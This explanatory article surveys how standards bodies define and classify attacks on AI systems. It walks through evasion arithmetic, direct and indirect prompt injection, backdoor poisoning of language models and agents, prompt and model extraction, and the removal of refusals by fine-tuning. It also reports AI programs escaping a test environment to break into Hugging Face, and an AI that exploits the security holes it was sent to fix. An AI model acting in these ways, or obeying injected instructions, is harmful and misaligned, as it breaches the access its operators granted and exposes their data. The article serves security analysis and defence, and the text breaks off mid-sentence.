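# What counts as an attack on an AI system: threat ontologies for cyber and physical security

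## The words used about attacks, and the parts of an AI system

A threat ontology describes the elements of an attack on a system (who attacks, what they target, which weakness they use and what results) and how those elements relate. In October 2019, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) announced that a new group would write one for artificial intelligence. The group's founding members included BT, Huawei, Telefónica and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. ETSI (2019) said the work was needed because there was no "common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI", or of how people might create, host and spread one.

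ETSI first published the result as a report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022), and then in March 2025 as technical specification TS 104 050, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025). The 2019 complaint still appears in the AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry for the specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, which the Hub last updated in March 2026. This is weak evidence that nothing has changed since then, because the entry repeats the stated purpose of the work and is not based on a new review of the field.

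In practice, the definition of an attack determines who hears about an event, what engineers test for, whether an insurer pays and how the owner repairs the damage. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies, and that companies are unsure whether an autonomous AI system fits the policies' definition of an attacker. The article gives the case of a company that lets an AI program into its network to fix security holes. With no hacker involved, the program exploits one of the holes, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

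Insurance cover seems to depend more on whether access was authorised than on the nature of the attacker. In July 2026, AI programs that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The law firm Stewarts argues in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a victim in that position may well have cover, since typical policies pay for unauthorised access whoever or whatever gained it. A company whose own program deletes its records using valid credentials is in a weaker position. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that nothing may trigger the policy in that case, because nobody broke in. Both conclusions are based on policy wording, and very few actual claims exist to check them against.

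Testing and repair also depend on what counts as an attack. The EU's AI Act requires testing of high-risk AI systems, partly to find suitable risk-management measures, as ETSI noted in a January 2025 report on the problems of securing AI. A tester who thinks of attacks only as break-ins to servers will not try holding a doctored photograph up to a camera. A technician can restore a damaged file from a backup, but ETSI warns that once somebody has slipped malicious examples into a model's training data, the effect is extremely difficult to undo without substantial retraining, which takes large amounts of reliable data and computing power. An owner who files such an attack as a malfunction will call the maintenance contractor and may never tell the security team.

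### The basic terms, in one burglary

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and comes from a general method for analysing threats, vulnerabilities and risks in communications systems, which ETSI revised in February 2025. A burglary can illustrate how the terms fit together. A man forces the back window of a house, where the latch has been loose for years, and leaves with a box of jewellery.

| Term | Meaning | In the burglary |
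|---|---|---|
| Asset | Anything in a system that its owner wants to protect; it may be physical, human or logical | The jewellery, and the window too |
| Weakness | A property of an asset that a threat agent could exploit | The loose latch |
| Threat agent | The person, group or machine that carries out a threat | The burglar |
| Threat | The potential cause of an incident that may harm the system; it consists of an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action | The possibility that a burglar takes the jewellery |
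| Vulnerability | A weakness together with one or more threats that can exploit it | The loose latch, given that burglars can reach it |
| Attack | A particular case of a threat agent carrying out a threat | The break-in on Tuesday night |
| Incident | An unwanted event that has happened, whether or not anyone intended it | The loss of the jewellery |
| Countermeasure | Something that protects against a threat | A new latch, or an alarm |
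| Risk | The potential that a threat will exploit a vulnerability and cause harm | High, if burglaries are common and the jewellery is valuable |

ETSI distinguishes between "weakness" and "vulnerability", which everyday speech treats as synonyms. A loose latch on a fourth-floor window above a sheer wall is a weakness, but it isn't a vulnerability as long as nobody can reach it. If a neighbour then puts up scaffolding that reaches the window, the house has a new vulnerability although nothing in the house has changed. This is why ETSI tells analysts to review their conclusions after any change to the system or its surroundings.

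Attacks and incidents can also occur separately. If a dog barks and the man runs off before he touches the window, there has been an attack but no theft. If a storm blows the window open and rain ruins the carpet, the owner has an incident that nobody caused on purpose. An ETSI European Standard on AI security from December 2025 likewise defines an "adversarial attack" as an attempt, which need not succeed. But its definition covers only attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, so it is much narrower than the one in the table.

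ETSI's method calculates risk as the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its impact. The owner of the house can therefore lower the risk by fitting a better latch, which makes a break-in less likely, or by moving the jewellery to a bank, which reduces the loss if one happens. The method also treats countermeasures as assets, which can have weaknesses of their own, such as an alarm code on a note by the door. ETSI cautions that each protective feature makes the system more complex, and that at some point the owner can no longer protect all of it.

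The term "threat agent" is less settled than it appears in the table. ETSI defines it as an entity that can act adversely on an asset, which fits the burglar. In a later note in the same document, ETSI uses the term for a specific means of carrying out a threat, which seems closer to his crowbar. The difference hardly matters for a burglary, but it does for an AI program that breaks into a network on its own initiative, because the insurers' question is close to asking whether the program is the burglar or the crowbar.

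### A door lock that recognises faces

Suppose the owner of an office building replaces the badge reader at the front door with a face-recognition lock. This is an ordinary arrangement.

A camera above the door photographs whoever stands in front of it and sends the picture to a small computer in a cupboard behind reception. This hardware runs a model, which ETSI defines as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data. The model in the lock turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it on many thousands of labelled photographs of people who have never been near the building, until pictures of the same person gave similar lists and pictures of different people gave dissimilar ones.

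Ordinary software then decides whether to unlock the door. It stores one list of numbers for every employee, which the model *f* produced from a photograph that reception took on the employee's first day. When a new picture *x* arrives, the software measures the distance *d* between its list, *f*(*x*), and the list for each of the staff photographs *e₁* to *eₙ*. It sends an unlocking signal to the electric bolt if the smallest of the values *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*eᵢ*)) is below a threshold *t*, which the owner chooses. A higher threshold lets in more employees when the light is bad, but also more strangers. In practice no setting prevents both locking out employees and admitting strangers, so the door will sometimes open to a stranger even when there is no attack.

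The people around the lock are part of the system. ETSI lists their roles, using face recognition as its example. The data owner is the organisation that installs the service, the provider is the vendor of the recognition software, and the training data provider is the firm that labelled the faces. The consumers are the employees. "Outsiders" are all those who can influence what goes into the system, including guests, external attackers and, confusingly, insiders with bad intentions. One person can have several roles. For example, an employee whose picture at the door is used in the next round of training also becomes a supplier of training data, probably without knowing it.

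Security specialists describe what an owner wants to preserve in such a system with three properties:

- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can get at information. The building loses it when somebody copies the staff photographs.
- **Integrity** is the accuracy and completeness of information and of the methods that process it. A swapped staff photograph damages it, and so does a trick that makes the model match a stranger to the finance director.
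- **Availability** means that authorised people can use a thing when they need it. Employees lose it if they arrive on Monday to find spray paint over the lens.

The method that ETSI revised in 2025 includes authenticity and accountability under availability, so a building's entry log also falls under availability. Confidentiality, integrity and availability were all developed to describe the security of information. The method therefore classes a stranger in the corridor as a failure of integrity, although the building's owner will be worried about the theft of laptops.

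The two periods in the model's life that matter most for security are training and use. During training, the developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. During use, which engineers call inference, the model applies those parameters to new pictures. ETSI divides the model's life into nine stages, shown here with the lock as the example: data acquisition (collecting photographs), data curation (labelling and cleaning them), model design, build (writing the code), training, testing (on photographs the developers held back), deployment (installing the lock), results (letting people in) and updates (revising the model). ETSI finds security problems specific to machine learning at most of these stages, but only generic ones in model design and build. It regards training as the most critical stage because training sets the system's baseline behaviour.

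The two periods can be months apart. In the burglary, the jewellery goes missing minutes after the window is forced. With the lock, somebody at the labelling firm could attach the wrong names to a few hundred photographs in March, and the door might first open to the wrong person in October. ETSI notes that a compromised model can do no harm until someone deploys it or a model built on it. An investigator who looks only at the day of the incident will find a working camera and an undamaged bolt, with no sign of the attack.

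The lock is an example of predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts by turning an input into a category, a score or an estimate. Spam filters and credit scoring systems are also predictive AI. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, usually in answer to a written request. Examples include a chatbot that answers tenants' questions and a program that makes a convincing fake photograph of an employee. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, for instance by reading the reception inbox and issuing visitor passes. The term is easy to confuse with "threat agent", but an AI agent is a threat agent only when it carries out a threat.

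### Taxonomy and ontology

A taxonomy, one of two ways to organize threats to the lock, is a classification in which every entry is a kind of the entry above it. The older ETSI method has a taxonomy with four main branches under "threat": interception, manipulation, denial of service and repudiation (denying that one did something). Copying the camera's video feed is interception, spraying paint on the lens is denial of service, and falsely denying having entered on Saturday is repudiation by an employee. A fake staff photograph is a forgery, forgery is a kind of manipulation, and manipulation is a kind of threat.

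A list like this helps with counting and filing, but it doesn't record who forged the photograph, which asset was harmed or what made the forgery possible. An ontology adds those links. It consists of defined classes, the attributes of their members, and typed relations between classes, such as "a threat agent enacts a threat". In the lock example, an intruder (a threat agent) enacts a forgery (a threat), the forgery exploits an upload page that accepts photographs without any check (a weakness), and the page belongs to the staff database (an asset). Each statement joins things that a taxonomy would keep on separate lists. If the vendor later announces a fault in the upload page, the owner can follow the relations from the page to every threat that depends on it.

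ETSI gives two further reasons for the change. The first is that a simple taxonomy is poorly suited to attacks that combine several steps. An attacker who wants to replace a photograph may first have to log in under an administrator's name. A tree of "is a" entries can list the false login and the corrupted record, but it can't show that the first made the second possible. The second reason is that a simple taxonomy doesn't capture one-way relations such as trust. In ETSI's example, a pupil should trust a teacher, who need not trust the pupil. In the building, the owner relies on the vendor for updates, but the vendor doesn't rely on the owner for anything comparable.

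An ontology requires more agreement among its users, who need common names for the kinds of things and then common relations between them. ETSI concedes that most ontologies are incomplete, because each covers one domain while real things belong to several. Its example is the potato, which botanists group with the nightshades and cooks group with other foods. Knowing that the potato is related to the tomato would not tell anyone that it is used in poutine. An employee's photograph also belongs to several domains. The lock's installer treats it as a key, the vendor may want it as training data, and the company's lawyer sees it as personal data that somebody will have to delete when the employee leaves.

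## What attackers try to make an AI system do, learn or reveal

At the most general level, ETSI classifies threats to AI as it would threats to any other computer system, by whether the attacker wants to extract information from the system or affect how it operates. It divides threats to the model itself more finely, by whether the attacker wants to make the model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing.

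The face-recognition lock could suffer any of these attacks. A stranger could make the model do the wrong thing by altering his picture until the lock matches it to an employee. A worker at the labelling firm could make it learn the wrong thing by putting false names on photographs. A rival of the vendor could try thousands of pictures on the lock to copy the model, making it reveal something the vendor wanted to keep secret. These people need different kinds of access. The stranger controls only the input, the labeller controls training data, and the rival only has to see how the lock responds.

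### Do: inputs that produce the wrong output

ETSI's name for this class is evasion, and its example is an author of malicious software who rewrites a program until an AI-based security product classifies it as harmless. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes only what goes into it. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the attacker looks for a change *d* such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), where the size of *d* is at most *e*.

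(Here *d* is the change to the input, not the distance it stood for in the lock's formula.) The limit *e* matters because a large change could produce a picture of a different person, which ought to get a different answer. Slightly altering the pixels in a picture of the same person ought not to change the answer. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that people often can't see the alteration. Some attackers need only a wrong answer, but the stranger at the door needs a particular one, because the lock has to identify him as somebody on the staff.

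A very simple model shows how small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose that a model describes each input by 1,000 numbers, called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and accepts the input if the total score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain input scores −0.3, so the model rejects it. The attacker now raises each feature that has a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers each feature that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each of these moves adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score, and there are 1,000 of them:

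new score = −0.3 + (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05) = −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2

The model accepts the input, although no feature has moved by more than 0.05. Moving each feature by anything over 0.03 would have been enough. The attack works because many tiny changes all push the score the same way. With ten features instead of 1,000, the same moves would add only 0.005. If the attacker moved each of the 1,000 features up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 0.016. A tester who tries a model on random noise may therefore find it reliable, while an attacker who knows the weights can still reverse its decision.

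Real image models are not linear, but an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how a slight change in each pixel affects the output, and use the results in place of the weights in the example. An attacker without a copy can estimate these effects by sending inputs and observing the outputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. This attacker can also build a substitute model and develop the altered input on it, because inputs that fool one model often fool another.

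Attackers outside the laboratory may not use mathematical methods to create adversarial examples. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. Mathematical methods are a poor guide to what most attackers do, though they show what a capable attacker could do. Physical forms of evasion, such as printed spectacle frames, have to work from different angles and in different light.

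One of the better defences is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered inputs and train the model on them with the correct labels. It usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so the office door would fail to open for more employees.

A language model produces text by predicting how a given text continues, so an attack on it can be a plain sentence. Suppose the building's owner sets up a chatbot for tenants. The developer writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, which might restrict the chatbot to questions about the building. The software combines these instructions, the tenant's question and any documents it has looked up into one long text for the model. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, someone else puts instructions into a web page, document or email that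 the model will read later, and the user is often the victim. For example, a visitor might send an email with a line that tells the AI agent handling the reception inbox to issue a pass for every floor.

Vassilev and colleagues attribute the problem to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the entry is never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to prioritise the system prompt, but the markers are only more text, and unusual wording may overcome the model's learned tendency. The model also cannot ignore the content of an email if its task is to summarise or answer it. Vassilev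 and colleagues conclude that current defences do not give full protection, and suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage by, for example, using several models with different permissions.

Prompt injection meets ETSI's condition for "do", since the attacker controls the input and not the model. Unlike in evasion, the limit *e* does not apply, because an injected paragraph can be long and visible. There may also be no correct answer to compare the output with, as there is in face recognition. The output is wrong in the sense that it serves somebody other than the operator or the user.

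### Learn: poisoned data and poisoned models

In this class the attacker controls some of the training data, the model or both. Data poisoning adds or alters training examples, while model poisoning changes the model's parameters directly. A supplier might poison a model before handing it over. A participant in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, might also poison the model.

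Poisoning can be indiscriminate or targeted. A labeller who puts wrong names on random training photographs would make the lock worse at recognising everybody. Developers would probably notice this, because accuracy falls in ordinary tests. In a targeted attack, a labeller might mislabel only the pictures of two people, so that the model treats them as the same person but works normally for everyone else.

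A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular signal, called a trigger. The attacker adds training examples in which the trigger always appears with a certain answer, and the model learns to connect them. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests. ETSI points out that an attacker with a backdoor can carry out evasion reliably, so an attack on what the model learns can prepare a later attack on what it does. A backdoor also requires more of the attacker, who has to influence the training data and later get the trigger in front of the model.

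Earlier studies of data poisoning in language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so poisoning that share would be impractical for the largest ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

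The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions, aiming to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, or 72 in total.

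The researchers measured success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, while 100 documents did not produce a successful attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. When the team instead poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference.

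This is good evidence that more clean data doesn't dilute a simple backdoor. It is weaker evidence about the assistants people use, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since filled part of this gap. They poisoned only the first stage of training and built AI agents that could run commands on a computer. The backdoors survived the later, clean stages, and a trigger could make the agents run a command the attacker chose. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the more effective of two kinds of trigger succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts for a model with 600 million parameters, and on 92.7% for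 one with 4 billion. The other kind reached only 10.5% in the larger model.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their training text, or about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Their attack still succeeded some of the time when they cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. So a small quantity may be enough to give an agent an unreliable backdoor, but the 92.7% result took far more.

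The figure of 250 doesn't hold for every backdoor either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that tested a backdoor meant to make an agent use its tools in secret. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750, and it became common only from about 1,000.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a finished training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the set. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting. The figure of 250 documents therefore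 understates the work for an outsider, though not for a dishonest employee who can edit the training set directly.

### Reveal: information about the data or the model

A trained model contains information about its training data, and an attacker may be able to recover some of that information just by using the model.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can work because models usually fit the examples they trained on better than new ones. In a simple version, the attacker calculates the model's loss on the record, a number that measures how badly the model fits it, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. The guess can be wrong, since a very typical record will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. More careful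 attacks compare models that trained on the record with models that didn't. A correct guess can do harm even though it reveals only one bit of information. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a man's record was in it learns that he probably has the disease.

Reconstruction goes further and recovers the content of the training data. An attack on a face classifier may produce an image that resembles a person's training pictures without reproducing any one of them. Language models sometimes repeat memorised passages word for word. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who gave a model one sentence from a *New York Times* article and extracted further fragments one by one. The more an attacker already has, the more they can extract, and larger models are more prone to exact repetition.

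Similar techniques can extract a system prompt, which a company may regard as a trade secret. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. They also report that certain models leaked private details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though the models sometimes attached the details to the wrong person. The underlying studies show that such leaks happen, but they are older than the 2025 taxonomy and are a poor estimate of how often current systems leak.

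In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model. A linear model with 1,000 features is easy to copy if it shows users its exact scores. An input with every feature at zero gives the constant term, and one further input for each feature gives that feature's weight, so 1,001 queries are enough for a perfect copy. Large neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that exact extraction is impossible, and attackers settle for a substitute that performs the task about as well. Still, researchers with only ordinary query access to commercial language models worked out the size of their internal layers, which the companies had not published, and recovered one layer almost completely.

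A stolen model may be worth money, but ETSI notes that it can also help an attacker prepare another attack. The attacker in the linear example had to know which weights were positive and which were negative. Someone who has extracted the model knows this, and can work out an evasion attack on the copy without sending the real system any suspicious inputs.

Differential privacy, the best-understood defence, protects the training data by adding random noise during training, so that the result depends very little on any one record. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε), where the developer chooses ε. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker can learn little about any one record. A small ε reduces accuracy, so organisations often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for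 its 2020 release, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million. The real protection may be much better than this worst-case figure, but the guarantee alone rules out very little. Differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, so a requirement to "prevent the model from revealing things" covers at least two problems with different solutions.

### Attacks that strain the division

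An attacker can send inputs that make a model use far more time or energy than usual, which Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack. Such an attack can leave other users waiting even if every answer is correct, the model learns nothing new and no information leaks. ETSI defines "do" as causing an incorrect output, which on a plain reading excludes these attacks. ETSI discusses loss of availability elsewhere, but attributes it to inaccurate inferences and degraded performance.

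The best reply is that a model's speed is part of what it does. If the lock needs ten minutes to recognise an employee, she is no better off than if it had rejected her. This seems right, but the definition would have to change to count an output as wrong when it comes too late or uses too much energy. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, avoids this problem by treating energy-latency attacks as a separate class and listing resource exhaustion as a possible impact.

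Jailbreaks raise a different problem. A chatbot may give an accurate answer when a user gets it to explain something its developer has restricted, so it isn't obvious what the model has done wrong. It also hasn't revealed a secret in ETSI's sense if the information is neither about the model nor a record from its training data. A jailbreak still belongs under "do" if "wrong" means contrary to what the developer intended, a standard ETSI already uses when it describes poisoning as making a model fail to operate as intended. Whether a jailbreak is also an attack depends on permission and harm.

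A user who wants a model to stop refusing requests can write an input that gets past its refusals or, with a copy of the model's parameters, remove the refusals by further training. ETSI's division would place the first under "do" and the second under "learn", although the user wants the same thing in both cases. ETSI presents "do", "learn" and "reveal" as aims, but in practice they seem to depend on whether the attacker can change the input or the model.

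The hardest case to classify is an AI agent whose tools an outsider has hijacked. Suppose an email to reception contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them by forwarding a week of the company's correspondence to a stranger. The agent has done the wrong thing, so "do" applies. It has also leaked information, but "reveal" in ETSI's definition covers the model and its training data, not correspondence. If the attacker had planted a backdoor during training, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, "learn" would apply too. Kiribuchi and colleagues object to sorting attacks by objective because the same attack then appears in several categories. They sort by technical method, so the hijacking would be prompt injection whatever the attacker did with the tools.

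ETSI's division still works if each verb describes one step of an attack rather than the whole attack. The outsider makes the model do the wrong thing, which breaches the confidentiality of the company's correspondence. If a backdoor came first, planting it was an earlier step, under "learn". Separating the steps gives the owner more than one place to intervene. She can require a person's approval before the agent forwards mail, and she can keep the most sensitive correspondence out of the inbox it reads.

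## Why the official definitions and catalogues disagree

The hijacked reception agent is hard to place in ETSI's division and in others. Other official documents put it in different classes, and at least one definition of prompt injection leaves it out. Much of this disagreement arose because machine-learning researchers, security practitioners, product-safety teams and legislators each described attacks on AI for their own purposes, and later documents borrowed from all of them.

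### Where the words came from

Researchers were the first to classify attacks on AI systems. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues asked how an opponent might mislead a program that learns, such as a spam filter or an intrusion detector. They called an attack "causative" if it influences the training and "exploratory" if it targets only the finished model. The distinction mattered for spam filters that kept learning from mail, because spammers had written some of it. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generates signatures of computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter.

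Later papers use these terms inconsistently. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) still equates poisoning with causative attacks. But *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) lists exploratory attacks separately from evasion and poisoning, whereas Barreno and colleagues would have called evasion exploratory because it doesn't touch the training. Holding a doctored photograph up to the door lock would therefore be an exploratory attack under their definition, but not under the 2018 paper's.

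Security practitioners started with the actions of intruders. In October 2020, Microsoft, the research non-profit MITRE and eleven other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. It extended ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do inside computer networks, which many security teams already used. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Jonathan Spring of Carnegie Mellon University, a contributor, thought a company could check its wider system without knowing much about how the machine learning works.

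In one case from the same article, an attacker used a misconfiguration to get into some of the infrastructure of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, and could have polluted its dataset from there. A researcher who studies poisoning would start with the polluted data, but a defender also has to worry about the misconfiguration. Only three of the 28 companies Microsoft had surveyed thought they had the tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

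Generative AI brought in product-safety teams, which focus on what customers do with a model. They train models to refuse certain requests, and some users try to get around the refusals. Vassilev and colleagues treat these attempts as a new area of attack and add "misuse" to the three attacker goals they use for predictive AI, which are to break availability, integrity or privacy. Misuse is an unusual goal for a security taxonomy because the attacker may be a paying customer, the system may keep working for everyone else, and the harm may fall on someone who has never used it.

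Legislators have another aim, which is to protect people from bad outcomes whatever the cause. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It calls for measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". A flaw can exist without an attacker, so the last item is out of place in a list of attacks. It makes more sense as something the provider has a duty to address, because a recruitment system that wrongly rejects an applicant harms them whether or not anyone attacked it.

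The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### What the definitions include

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has one of the narrower scopes. It limits adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems. It leaves attacks on the platform a model runs on to traditional cybersecurity, and it excludes design flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking. Under this definition, a thief who copies the lock's model by sending it thousands of pictures is carrying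 out an adversarial machine learning attack, while one who guesses an administrator's password and copies the model file is committing an ordinary computer crime.

The line between attacks on a model's statistics and attacks on its hardware is not clean. Vassilev and colleagues classify two kinds of hardware attack as model extraction. In one, researchers recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals that a device gives off. The other uses Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory chips by repeatedly accessing the same cells. Vassilev and colleagues seem to have included both because the result, a copied model, is one that the field already studies.

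Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with partner agencies abroad, used a broader definition in their guidelines of November 2023. The version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) describes adversarial machine learning as exploiting fundamental vulnerabilities in machine-learning components, "including hardware, software, workflows and supply chains". The word "fundamental" may exclude a guessable password, but a supplier who inserts malicious code into a software library fits this definition much more easily than NIST's.

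The NCSC itself has used at least three scopes. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning*, which predates the joint guidelines of 2023, covers attacks on the "unique characteristics" of machine learning or AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*. The 2023 guidelines added hardware and supply chains. The centre's 2026 paper returned to weaknesses specific to the architecture, training or operation of models, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, but it still has a class for attacks on model hardware. A plausible explanation is that the 2023 guidelines were for companies that have to secure everything they sell, while the other two documents were for people who wanted to know what is different about machine learning.

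ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (European Standard EN 304 223, December 2025) limits adversarial attacks to specially crafted inputs, yet it defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. These definitions conflict because the glossary defines "input data" as data for which the system calculates an output. If a dishonest labeller poisons a system by tampering with photographs, those photographs are training data.

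The definition covers data poisoning if "inputs" means anything that goes into a model or its training. This reading is plausible, since *Careful What You Wish For* also describes poisoning as the injection of specially crafted points into the training data. But the definition would still exclude model poisoning, because a supplier who changes a model's parameters directly injects no crafted input.

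EN 304 223 also has 25 informative references, including NIST's taxonomy, MITRE's catalogue and OWASP's AI Exchange, but not TS 104 050, the threat ontology that ETSI had published nine months earlier. The trade association techUK says in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the standard builds on the 2023 guidelines and a British government code of practice. This may explain the omission, since the standard's vocabulary probably came from those documents rather than from ETSI's own ontology work.

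ETSI cites the 2023 edition of the NIST report, and under ETSI's rules only the cited version of a specific reference applies. According to SecurityWeek, NIST then had a class called "abuse attacks", in which the attacker compromises legitimate sources of data. The 2025 index does not include this class, although "abuse" is still in the report's list of keywords. A company that follows ETSI's reference will therefore find a category that NIST has dropped.

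### How the catalogues sort attacks

A definition settles what belongs in a catalogue, but the people who compile it still have to decide how to arrange the entries.

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The stranger who alters his picture to fool the lock is attacking a predictive system in use. His goal is to violate its integrity, and he controls the data it receives. He could know everything about the model (a white-box attack), little or nothing (a black-box attack), or something in between (a gray-box attack). Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and regard white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

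MITRE turned the 2020 matrix into *ATLAS* (2020), which sorts attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is what the intruder is trying to achieve at a given point, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Fourteen of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 version correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, such as gaining initial access or stealing passwords. The other two are getting access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one, for example by training a substitute model.

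MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the steps of an intruder's campaign, including those that don't touch the victim's system. One technique is to search journals and conference papers for details of the victim's models. In ETSI's terms, reading a journal would hardly count as an attack, because it does nothing adverse to an asset. A security team may still want to know about it, since it affects what the company should publish. MITRE also labels each technique by maturity, as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". Searching journals is labelled only "feasible", while the general technique of acquiring public AI artifacts is labelled "realized". NIST's index has no comparable label, so a reader can't tell from it which attacks criminals have used.

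The NCSC's 2026 paper separates what an attacker does from why they do it. Digital Watch lists seven classes of attack: data poisoning, malicious training, manipulation of a model's input, manipulation of its artifacts, attacks on its hardware, model inversion (inferring training data from a model's outputs) and model characterisation.

The paper then links each class to one or more of eight goals. Among other things, an attacker may want to scout out a system, make it work less well, waste its resources, plant hidden behaviours in it, escape detection, steal data or get wider access to the system. The attacks on speed and energy that fit badly under ETSI's "do" fit under "wasting resources". The classes and goals form a grid with 56 possible pairings, so the authors can add a goal without defining a new kind of attack.

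OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, ranks risks. Its 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications starts with prompt injection and also includes sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency and misinformation. Prompt injection is something an attacker does, disclosure is a result, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions than it needs, is what ETSI would call a weakness. Misinformation can occur without any attacker. Mixing these categories would be a fault in a taxonomy, but the list is meant to help developers decide what to address first, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether a risk is a cause or an effect.

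OWASP also has more than one list. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers to three OWASP resources, including a separate top ten for machine learning.

For AI agents, recent researchers have given up on finding a single best heading. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and argue that classifications organised mainly by one dimension can hide the path an attack takes. An instruction may enter through a web page, settle in the agent's memory and cause an unauthorised payment a week later. They describe each threat by four properties instead:

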